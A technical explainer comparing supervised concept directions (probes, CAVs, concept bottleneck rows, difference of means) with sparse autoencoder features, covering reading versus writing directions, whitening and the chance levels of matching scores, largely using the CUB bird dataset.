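# Comparing supervised concept directions with sparse autoencoder features

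## Concept directions and sparse autoencoder features

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network in terms people can understand. Much of it searches for human concepts, such as "striped" or "written in French", in the numbers a network computes between input and output. Researchers either learn a vector from examples labelled for a concept, or train a second model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on unlabelled data and inspect the vectors it learns. Both kinds of vector are in the same space, so they can be compared geometrically.

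The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) is a convenient example. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and crowdworkers marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes like wing colour, beak shape or "striped belly". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that these labels are rough because each came from a single crowdworker with no birding expertise, and people may disagree about whether a belly is red or rufous. They therefore gave each species the majority label for each attribute and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. The cleaned label "striped belly" thus describes the species, so it applies even to a photograph in which a branch hides the bird's belly.

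### Activations, directions and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers a network produces at a given layer for a given input. The last block of ResNet-50, a common image network, outputs 2,048 numbers for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid over the photograph. Averaging over the grid gives one activation of 2,048 numbers per photograph, which is a point in 2,048-dimensional space.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in this space. If $a$ is the activation, $v_i$ the direction of concept $i$ and $s_i$ the strength with which the concept is present, then

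$$a \approx s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + s_3 v_3 + \dots$$

A photograph of an animal with a striped belly would have an activation shifted some way along the "striped belly" direction. Only the step from concept strengths to activation is linear, and whether a photograph shows stripes is still a complicated function of its pixels. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularized the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They cite the older finding that word vectors allow a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They also argue that we should expect directions because most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction.

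Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent everything they use as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some things that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute because it allows for concepts that have no direction. Whether a concept appears to have a direction can also depend on how researchers define it. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but they distinguished "my" stones from "yours" with 99% accuracy at one of the layers. Linear probes and SAEs both still rely on the hypothesis, which *Understanding AI from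 the Inside* (2026) calls a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

A space of 2,048 dimensions has only 2,048 directions at right angles to each other, and a network may need to represent many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement they call superposition. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept makes others appear slightly present too, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping concepts then seldom occur together. In one of their toy experiments, a small network had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network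 stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each property was absent from 90% of inputs, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three directions of length one represent striped belly, red wing and long beak. They lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. If a bird has only the striped belly, with strength $t$, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative values to zero (ReLU) removes the interference and recovers the correct strengths exactly. But if all three attributes are present with equal strength, the three vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for a bird with none of them, so no method can tell the two birds apart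 from the activation.

Superposition is one explanation for polysemanticity, the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues note that rotating a set of perpendicular directions away from the neurons' axes also produces polysemantic neurons. In either case, researchers have to look for directions that don't line up with any single neuron.

### Directions learned from labels

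The simplest way to obtain a concept direction is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a measuring instrument for each layer. For a single concept the probe estimates

$$P(\text{striped belly}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to the labels and leaves the network itself untouched. The weight vector $w$ is the concept direction.

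A concept can be readable from a network's activations even if the network has learned nothing about it. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained digit-recognition network, its random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A poor probe score also does not prove that a concept is missing. Shi and colleagues consider two rare, independent properties that share one dimension and point in opposite directions along it. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each property, however rare they are, while a readout with a ReLU explains nearly all of it if they are rare enough.

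The concept activation vector (CAV) has much the same mathematics and a different purpose. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted people without machine-learning training to be able to define a concept with a handful of pictures. For "striped", an analyst gathers photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is the set of points where $w \cdot a + b = 0$, and the CAV is the unit vector at right angles to it:

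$$v_{\text{CAV}} = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Kim and colleagues then move an activation slightly along the CAV and measure how the network's score for a class changes, for example how much a step in the "stripes" direction raises the score for "zebra". Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random sets, so the researchers repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and discard concepts whose effect is inconsistent across runs.

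Difference of means needs no classifier. The researcher averages the activations of the photographs with a striped belly, averages those without, and subtracts:

$$v_{\text{DM}} = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

The difference of means can point in quite a different direction from a probe trained on the same photographs. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, explains this with a second property that varies independently of the concept but whose direction overlaps with the concept's. A classifier separates the classes better when its weights tilt away from the second property's direction, but this tilt also moves them off the concept's own direction. The classifier's weights are good for reading the concept, while the difference of means estimates what the concept adds to the activation. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning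 Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, therefore give every concept two directions.

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) learns many directions at once. It is a classifier that first predicts labelled concepts and then predicts the class from those predictions alone. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write its two steps as

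$$\hat{c} = \sigma(W_c\, a + b_c), \qquad \hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_y\, \hat{c} + b_y).$$

For CUB, $\hat{c}$ is a list of 112 attribute scores between 0 and 1, and $\hat{y}$ gives a probability for each of the 200 species. Each row of $W_c$ is the concept direction of one attribute. Koh and colleagues tried several training schemes. In the joint scheme, the loss is the species error plus the attribute error multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. It got 3.1% of attribute labels wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

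Despite their lower attribute error, the rows can be misleading as concept directions. Joint training lets the species loss change the attributes wherever that helps to identify the bird. Species-level labels also contribute to the problem, since a model that recognises the species can predict the belly pattern without seeing the belly. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) raises this concern about "curved beak", which a model might predict from other cues to the species. A row labelled "striped belly" may therefore point partly towards "looks like one of the species with striped bellies".

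### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder receives activations and no labels. It learns to rebuild each activation from a few vectors out of a large stock. Take an activation $a$ of $n$ numbers and an SAE with $m$ features. Feature $j$ has an encoder vector $e_j$, a bias $b_j$ and an atom $d_j$, which is a vector usually fixed to length one. The encoder computes how active the feature is, and the decoder adds up the atoms in proportion:

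$$z_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot a + b_j), \qquad \hat{a} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list of activities $z$ is the code of that activation, and the atoms together form the dictionary. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed starting point shared by all inputs. Training lowers a loss with two parts,

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m),$$

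of which the left part, the reconstruction loss, punishes inaccurate rebuilding and the right part punishes codes with a lot of activity. Because of the ReLU no activity is ever negative, so a feature can add its atom to the sum but cannot subtract it. The encoder works much like the readout in the plane with three directions, where a dot product followed by a ReLU filtered out the interference.

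The ratio $m/n$ is the expansion factor. Rocchi and colleagues use a factor of 2 by default, which gives 4,096 atoms for activations of 2,048 numbers. If networks use superposition, the dictionary needs more atoms than the space has dimensions, whereas older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. The sparsity requirement reflects the assumption, stated by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that any one sentence or picture contains few concepts, even though a whole dataset may span a great many.

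SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse, though some constrain the dictionary instead.

- The ReLU (or "vanilla") SAE is the one above. Its penalty also shrinks the activities of features that ought to be active, which makes the rebuilt activation somewhat too weak.
- TopK keeps the $K$ most active features for each input and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a cluttered photograph can use more features than a plain one as long as the average is $K$.
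- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Activity below it becomes zero and activity above it passes through at full strength.
- Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested dolls, must rebuild the activation from a small first part of the dictionary alone, then from a larger part, and so on up to the whole. This encourages the early features to stay general.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time. They take the atom that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and look for the best atom for what remains.
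- Archetypal SAEs restrict each atom to the convex hull of the activations, so that every atom is a weighted average of real ones.

*AbsTopK* (2025) proves that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK steps each solve a small optimisation problem that balances closeness to the input against a penalty for using features, with a different penalty for each step. TopK alone could keep a negative number, so its original version adds a ReLU to prevent this.

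Training does not give features names. A researcher looks at the photographs on which a feature is most active and guesses what they have in common, or asks a language model to guess. The features may not match the categories people use for birds. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an SAE might split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. The two features together would capture the label, but neither would track it well alone.

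### Why researchers compare the two

An SAE's features cannot be checked against a known set of correct ones. Rocchi and colleagues stress that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a low reconstruction loss does not show which one, if any, captures meaningful concepts; small changes in training can produce quite different dictionaries. Scores based on how well a verbal description predicts a feature's activity do not show this conclusively either. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

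Labelled concepts provide an external check on a dictionary. If there is good reason to think that a network represents striped bellies, then a dictionary for that network should contain an atom or a small group of atoms that represents them. Rocchi and colleagues test for groups by checking whether a concept direction lies in or near the concept cone, the set of non-negative weighted sums of the atoms. They call the supervised concepts a partial reference because agreement makes a dictionary more plausible without proving it correct. They also acknowledge that the reference reflects its makers' choices, biases and labelling errors.

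The check can only cover concepts that people have labelled, and CUB's labels leave out a lot. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* found that classifiers given the true attribute labels of each photograph identified only about 37% of species correctly. Published bottleneck models typically exceed 70%. Careless labelling may account for part of the gap, but the models evidently get information from the photographs that the attribute labels do not contain.

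An SAE might find concepts that nobody specified in advance, which a probe cannot do. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for this purpose, even if simpler methods do better once the concept is known. A CBM needs a list of concepts before training, whereas an SAE produces one. If an SAE feature is active on photographs of birds in flight but nobody labelled flight, the feature will match none of the 112 attributes, and a comparison with the labels will count it the same way as a meaningless feature. Telling these two cases apart takes further evidence, such as looking at the photographs or running an experiment that changes one attribute and leaves the rest of the picture alone.

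## Directions that read a concept and directions that write it

A researcher comparing the concept "striped belly" with an SAE feature has to choose between two vectors for each. The reading direction is the vector whose dot product with an activation estimates how strongly the concept is present. The writing direction is the vector by which the activation changes when the concept is present.

| | Reading direction | Writing direction |
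|---|---|---|
| From labels | probe weights, CAV, row of a CBM | difference of means |
| From an SAE | encoder vector | atom |

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before interpretability researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) wrote *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* for people who train classifiers on brain recordings and then treat the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. They call the reading direction a filter and the writing direction a pattern. They warn that a surgeon who relied on a map of filter weights might cut in the wrong place.

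### A worked example

Suppose that a layer outputs only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $z$ be the strength of the concept "striped belly" and $n$ a distractor, such as the brightness of the background. The two are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and

$$x_1 = z + 3n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

If $z$ rises by one while the background is held fixed, $x_1$ rises by one and $x_2$ stays the same. The writing direction is therefore $(1, 0)$.

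Reading the concept is harder. The background accounts for nine tenths of the variance of $x_1$, so $x_1$ alone has a correlation of only 0.32 with the stripes. The other number, $x_2$, contains no information about stripes at all, but it measures the background, which makes it possible to subtract the background out: $x_1 - 3x_2 = z$. The exact reading direction is $(1, -3)$. Its cosine with the writing direction is

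$$\frac{(1,-3)\cdot(1,0)}{\sqrt{10}\cdot 1} \approx 0.32,$$

an angle of about 72 degrees, although both vectors are correct. The cosine depends on how strongly the distractor enters $x_1$. Haufe and colleagues use a version with a coefficient of 1 in place of 3 and a heartbeat as the distractor, which gives a cosine of 0.71. A coefficient of 10 would give 0.10.

Reading with the writing direction, or writing with the reading direction, causes errors. The dot product of an activation with $(1, 0)$ is $x_1$, which is mostly background. Adding $(1, -3)$ to an activation to add stripes also changes the background $n$, whose writing direction is $(3, 1)$. Since $(1,-3) = 10\,(1,0) - 3\,(3,1)$, the edit raises stripes by ten and lowers the background by three.

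### From one direction to the other

For a linear model, the covariance matrix of the activations links the two directions. Take activations $a$ with their mean subtracted and a reading $\hat{s} = w \cdot a$. The matching writing direction is the vector $v$ in

$$a = v\,\hat{s} + r,$$

where the remainder $r$ is uncorrelated with $\hat{s}$. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat{s}$ eliminates the remainder and leaves $\text{Cov}(a, \hat{s}) = v\,\text{Var}(\hat{s})$. Since $\hat{s} = w \cdot a$, the left side equals $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. So

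$$v = \frac{\Sigma w}{\text{Var}(\hat{s})}.$$

In the example, $x_1$ has variance 10, $x_2$ has variance 1 and their covariance is 3. The reading $\hat{s} = z$ has variance one, so

$$v = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $(1,0)$ by the inverse of the matrix gives back $(1,-3)$. The two directions coincide if the activations vary equally in every direction, because $\Sigma$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix. This requires the activations to be uncorrelated, and Haufe and colleagues note that the channels in real brain recordings hardly ever are.

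They tested the formula on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. The raw weights of an unregularised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising large weights raised this to between 0.65 and 0.76, depending on the penalty. After multiplication by the covariance matrix, the patterns from all three classifiers had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The raw weights also varied much more from one simulated dataset to the next than these patterns did. Forcing the weights to be sparse does not make this multiplication unnecessary, because a sparse filter can extract a signal that is spread over many sensors.

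The formula has two limits that matter for SAEs. First, it gives the writing direction of whatever $w$ reads, so if a probe for stripes partly reads the background, the converted vector will contain some background too. Second, it treats one reading at a time, so if two concepts tend to occur together, the vector for one includes part of the other. For a set of readings, Haufe and colleagues give the matrix version $V = \Sigma W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$, in which the inverse covariance of the readings corrects for their correlations. An SAE also fits all its atoms jointly, so an atom may differ from the vector that the one-at-a-time formula gives for its encoder vector. The encoder's ReLU adds a further discrepancy, because the derivation assumes a linear reading.

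### Pattern-based concept vectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to concept activation vectors. The usual CAV comes from a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. They reversed the regression and predicted each number in the activation from the label, which gives

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(a, t)}{\text{Var}(t)}$$

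for a label $t$. With yes-or-no labels, this pattern-based CAV has the same direction as the difference of means.

The researchers added concepts to images themselves so that they could calculate the true writing direction. They printed timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped body parts on computer-generated birds. The true direction is the activation of an image with the concept minus that of the same image without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 image network, and for all three datasets, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than ordinary CAVs were. Ordinary CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The results show that the two kinds of vector differ substantially in real networks, but not that pattern-based CAVs are better in general, because the test only measures writing.

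The choice of direction affects the sensitivity test that Kim and colleagues invented CAVs for. The test moves activations along the vector, so it needs a writing direction. Pahde and colleagues built bird classes that differed reliably in just one body part, so the network had to use that part. Pattern-based CAVs gave the highest possible sensitivity score for VGG16, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18, while ordinary CAVs did so only for ResNet18.

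Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to train networks not to rely on the timestamps. In VGG16, the pattern-based CAV reduced the share of the prediction that an attribution method traced to the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while the best ordinary CAV reduced it to 54%. In ResNet18, the share fell only from 30% to 28%. ResNet18's accuracy on images with timestamps rose from 54% to 73%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%. The researchers still recommend ordinary CAVs for deciding whether a concept is present, for example when building a concept bottleneck on top of a trained network.

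### Learning the two directions together

Doumanoglou and colleagues learn paired reading and writing directions without labels. They model the activation of an image patch as a sum of concept directions, distractor directions and a constant. A vector can read one concept exactly only if it is at right angles to the writing directions of all other concepts and the distractors. Their training loss therefore penalises any overlap between the reading direction of one concept and the writing direction of another.

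They estimate each writing direction from the covariance between activations and readings, as Haufe and colleagues do, but only over patches that contain the concept. This restriction matters when concepts exclude each other. A patch that shows a car does not show a tree, so a covariance over all patches would mix "less tree" into the direction for "car".

On synthetic data with three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions, the method recovered the true writing directions almost perfectly. Its readings of concept strength, which ranged from 0 to 5, had a typical error of 0.06. Without the penalty on overlap, the error was 0.31 and the writing directions were less accurate.

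The correct writing directions aren't known for real networks, so the researchers altered images step by step to increase a concept's reading and recorded how the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the learned writing directions had a cosine above 0.7 with this movement. That is far more than expected by chance in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but a cosine above 0.7 allows angles of up to about 45 degrees. The share was about the same without the penalty on overlap, and the penalty's benefit is clear only in the synthetic data.

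The learned pairs were also easier to name than the output of older unsupervised methods. With 448 directions in ResNet18, the learned directions detected their assigned concepts with an average precision of about 0.82, compared with 0.67 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 0.25 for principal component analysis. But they had less influence on the network's predictions, with an average sensitivity score of about 0.6, compared with 0.69 and 0.73 for the two older methods.

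### Centring, scaling and the choice of inner product

The cosine between two vectors, even of the same kind, depends on how the researcher prepares the activations. Centring, which subtracts the average activation, changes vectors that start at the origin. Suppose that photographs with striped bellies have an average activation of $(10, 1)$ and the others $(10, -1)$. The cosine between these averages is 0.98, but it becomes −1 once the overall mean, $(10, 0)$, is subtracted. Centring doesn't change the difference of means or the weights of a probe with a freely fitted offset. An SAE's decoder bias has a similar role to centring, since without it some atoms would have to rebuild the mean.

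Scaling the data also changes how much the two directions differ. In the worked example, dividing each number by its standard deviation turns the reading direction into $(\sqrt{10}, -3)$ and leaves the writing direction along the first axis. The cosine between them rises from 0.32 to 0.73, even though the data contain the same information.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the general rule. If an invertible matrix $M$ turns each activation $a$ into $Ma$, then

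$$v \to Mv, \qquad w \to M^{-\top} w.$$

The inverse is needed to keep the reading $w \cdot a$ unchanged. SAE atoms transform like $v$ and encoder vectors like $w$, so the code can stay the same while the cosines change. Any invertible $M$ preserves the dot product $w \cdot v$, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve every cosine.

A network's own coordinates can be partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLUs, multiplying a neuron's output by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that changes under such a rewrite is a property of the particular parameters, not of the function the network computes. They accept that training produces one particular set of parameters, whose geometry is a fact about that network, but hold that researchers must show that the geometry is stable across training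 runs before generalising from it.

Scaling the activations before training can have a larger effect than scaling the finished vectors. An SAE's reconstruction loss uses squared error, so stretching one dimension increases the loss from errors there and can change which atoms the SAE learns. Scaling can also change the direction a probe learns if its training penalizes large weights.

### Whitening and the causal inner product

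Whitening makes the reading and writing directions the same. It multiplies the centred activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which gives them variance one in every direction. The reading direction becomes $\Sigma^{1/2} w$. The writing direction, which was proportional to $\Sigma w$, becomes proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma w = \Sigma^{1/2} w$. In the worked example, both become $(2, -3)/\sqrt{13}$, and their cosine rises from 0.32 to 1.

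Whitening also changes the angles between concepts. The writing directions of the stripes and the background, $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$, have a cosine of 0.95 before whitening. Afterwards they are at right angles, because the stripes and the background are uncorrelated. The drawback is that whitening magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary, including those that contain mostly noise.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) arrived at a closely related correction from a different problem in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the last step of a language model, a vector $\lambda$ represents the text so far and a vector $\gamma$ represents each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda \cdot \gamma)$. Applying any invertible matrix to the word vectors and its inverse transpose to the text vectors leaves every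 probability unchanged. The training objective therefore cannot favour one set of angles over another, so ordinary cosines between concepts may be meaningless.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product by requiring that causally separable concepts, meaning those that can vary freely of each other, are at right angles. English versus French and male versus female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They further assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to the causal inner product

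$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'.$$

The causal inner product equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the word vectors $\gamma$. It also converts a direction that reads a concept into one that writes it. For example, the difference between the word vectors for "queen" and "king" is a direction that reads gender from the text vector $\lambda$. Multiplying it by $\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ gives a direction that writes gender into $\lambda$.

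The researchers tested this with 27 concepts on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, word pairs such as "king" and "queen" lined up with a shared direction better than random pairs did. Most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product, and the exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as pairs of languages. When the researchers added the converted gender direction to the text vector for "Long live the", the most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen". In another experiment, the same direction did not affect the choice between "king" and "King".

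The right angles are weaker evidence than the successful edits. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Yao and colleagues summarise the objection that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway, and that whitening can produce more near-right angles. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows in a simplified model that gradient descent can push independent concepts towards right angles even though the training objective does not require it, so ordinary cosines may work without any correction.

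Park and colleagues do not cover intermediate layers, where most probes and SAEs operate. A researcher could whiten with the covariance of the activations there, but the result would depend on the choice of inputs. Park and colleagues sample words evenly from the vocabulary because concepts that are separable in principle may be correlated in ordinary text. Attributes are similarly correlated in the CUB photographs because they occur together in the same species.

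### Which vectors researchers can fairly compare

Cosine similarity is a fair way to compare two reading directions, or two writing directions, if both come from the same layer and from activations prepared in the same way. Probe weights, CAVs and CBM rows can therefore be compared with SAE encoder vectors, and differences of means with atoms. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers often compare probe weights with steering vectors, which are writing directions, just because both have the same number of entries, which is not enough to make the comparison fair.

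Before comparing a probe with an atom, the researcher should either multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations, or whiten the activations and transform the probe and the atom by their respective rules. In the worked example, the correct atom is 72 degrees from the unconverted probe, so matching by cosine would rank any unrelated atom within that angle above the correct one. The same caution applies when Rocchi and colleagues compare a cone of atoms with a cone generated by CBM rows, because those rows are reading directions.

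A plain dot product between a reading direction and a writing direction needs no conversion, but it measures a different quantity, which is how much the reading changes when the writing vector is added to the activation. For the reading direction $(1,-3)$, adding one unit of stripes, $(1,0)$, changes the reading by 1, and adding one unit of background, $(3,1)$, changes it by 0.

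## Matching one concept direction to one feature

The simplest comparison is to look for a single feature that corresponds to a labelled concept. If an SAE has a feature for "striped belly", that feature's atom should nearly align with the concept's writing direction, and the feature should be active on the photographs that have the label. Researchers measure these two kinds of agreement separately, and both results depend on how they pair features with concepts and on whether they average over features or concepts.

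### Best match and one-to-one assignment

Comparing every concept direction with every atom gives a table of cosines. Rocchi and colleagues keep 168 of the CUB attributes, so a dictionary of 4,096 atoms produces 688,128 cosines. A small invented example is enough to show how the matching rules differ:

| | Atom A | Atom B | Atom C |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped belly | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| striped wing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
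| long beak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The best-match rule pairs each concept with its closest atom, and the pairs have a mean cosine similarity of 0.67. Atom A is the closest match for two concepts, perhaps because it represents stripes in general.

One-to-one assignment forbids this reuse. It chooses the pairing $\pi$ that makes the total similarity as large as possible:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \cos(v_i, d_{\pi(i)}).$$

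The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. *PhysSAE* (2026) uses it to compare SAEs trained from different random starting points. In the example, the algorithm matches atom A to the striped wing, which has no other good candidate, leaving atom B for the striped belly. The mean falls to 0.60.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes two other rules. Greedy matching pairs the two directions with the highest cosine in the table, removes both, and repeats. Here it picks the pairs with cosines of 0.8 and then 0.5, which leaves the striped wing with 0.2. The mean is 0.50. The mutual-nearest-neighbour rule accepts a pair only if each member is the other's best match, so the striped wing gets no atom.

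The choice between best-match and one-to-one assignment often makes little difference when matching features between two SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, prefer assignment because the best-match rule can pair many features with the same partner, but they found that the vast majority of features had the same cosine under both rules. The choice may matter more for labelled attributes, because CUB has many related ones, such as the same pattern on several body parts, that could have the same best-matching atom.

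Paulo and Belrose count two features as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by atoms both pair them, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. When the two pairings disagreed, the cosines were usually low. A similar test on both reading and writing directions would suit labelled concepts.

An SAE can have a respectable average cosine while finding almost none of the right directions. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports results for SAEs trained on synthetic data built from 256 known directions. The median best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, but on average at most 3.6% of the directions had an atom with a cosine above 0.95, the study's criterion for recovery.

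Matching can also be used to label features. In *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for about 15,000 concepts in models that process text and images, and used them to label SAE atoms as desirable or undesirable. The concept vectors and the atoms are both writing directions, but the atoms were also initialized from the concept vectors, so a close match after training is weaker evidence that the SAE would have learned the concept without them.

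### The geometric alignment score

Rocchi and colleagues summarise the whole table in one number. Let $d_1, \dots, d_m$ be the atoms and $w_1, \dots, w_q$ the concept directions, which are the rows of a CBM. The geometric alignment score is

$$\rho_{\text{geom}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i\, \lvert \text{corr}(d_j, w_i) \rvert.$$

For each atom, it takes the closest concept direction, and then it averages over atoms. The top-k version replaces the maximum with the mean of the $k$ largest values:

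$$\rho_{\text{geom}}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(j)} \lvert \text{corr}(d_j, w_i) \rvert,$$

where $N_k(j)$ contains the $k$ concepts closest to atom $j$. Rocchi and colleagues use $k = 20$.

The correlation of two vectors is their cosine after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries. For example, the vectors $(3,1,2)$ and $(1,3,2)$ have a cosine of 0.71 but a correlation of −1. If atoms and concept directions all have mostly positive entries, their cosines will be high for that reason alone, and the correlation removes this effect. The two measures are nearly the same for random directions in a space with many dimensions.

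The absolute value discards the sign. Suppose an atom that represents a belly of one solid colour has a correlation of −0.8 with "striped belly". The score rates this atom as good a match as one with a correlation of +0.8. But an SAE feature can only add its atom, so this feature can't move an activation towards stripes, only away from them. Paulo and Belrose keep the sign when they match features.

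The score can also be low for a correct atom, because the CBM rows are reading directions.

### How high chance matches are

The cosine of two random directions in $n$ dimensions is approximately normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.022. Comparing an atom with 168 random directions gives 168 such cosines, and the score uses only the largest.

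For $k = 20$, the score averages the top 20/168, or 12%, of the absolute values. In a normal distribution, 12% of values lie more than 1.56 standard deviations from the mean, and their average distance from it is

$$\frac{2\,\varphi(1.56)}{20/168} \approx 1.99$$

standard deviations, where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. The chance level is therefore $1.99 \times 0.022 \approx 0.044$. Rocchi and colleagues report scores near 0.07 for TopK SAEs on ResNet-50 with these 168 attributes, about 1.6 times the chance level.

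For the single best match ($k = 1$), the same reasoning gives 0.064, and an untrained SAE in their experiments scored 0.063. The approximation also agrees with synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that among 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between a direction and any other was about 0.15 on average. The approximation gives 0.149.

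All of this assumes that directions are spread evenly over the space, which is doubtful for trained vectors. The SAE and the CBM are fitted to the same activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. If atoms and concept directions were spread evenly over only 800 of the 2,048 dimensions, the chance level for $k = 20$ would be 0.07. A score of 0.07 could then mean only that both sets of vectors lie in the same part of the space. *PhysSAE* uses random dictionaries of the same size as a reference, which corrects for the number of vectors but not for their uneven spread. Random directions drawn with the covariance of the activations would be a stricter reference.

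The chance level also rises with the number of concepts, because a larger pool makes a lucky match more likely. For $k = 20$ in 2,048 dimensions, it rises from 0.044 with the 168 bird attributes to 0.068 with the 3,545 concepts that Rocchi and colleagues use with ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For the networks ViT and DINOv2, whose activations have only 768 dimensions, it is 0.072 even with the 168 bird attributes. Scores for different networks or concept lists therefore can't be compared directly.

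One of their experiments illustrates the effect of pool size. They scored one fixed SAE, trained on a network that tells huskies from wolves, against CBMs with 10, 35 and 70 concepts. Geometric alignment rose from 0.050 to 0.063 and then 0.076, which they attribute to the richer vocabulary. These are presumably single-best-match scores, since ten concepts are too few for a top-20 average. The best match for random directions would rise from 0.042 to 0.053 and then 0.058, so chance alone would produce about two thirds of the increase.

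### Averaging over atoms or over concepts

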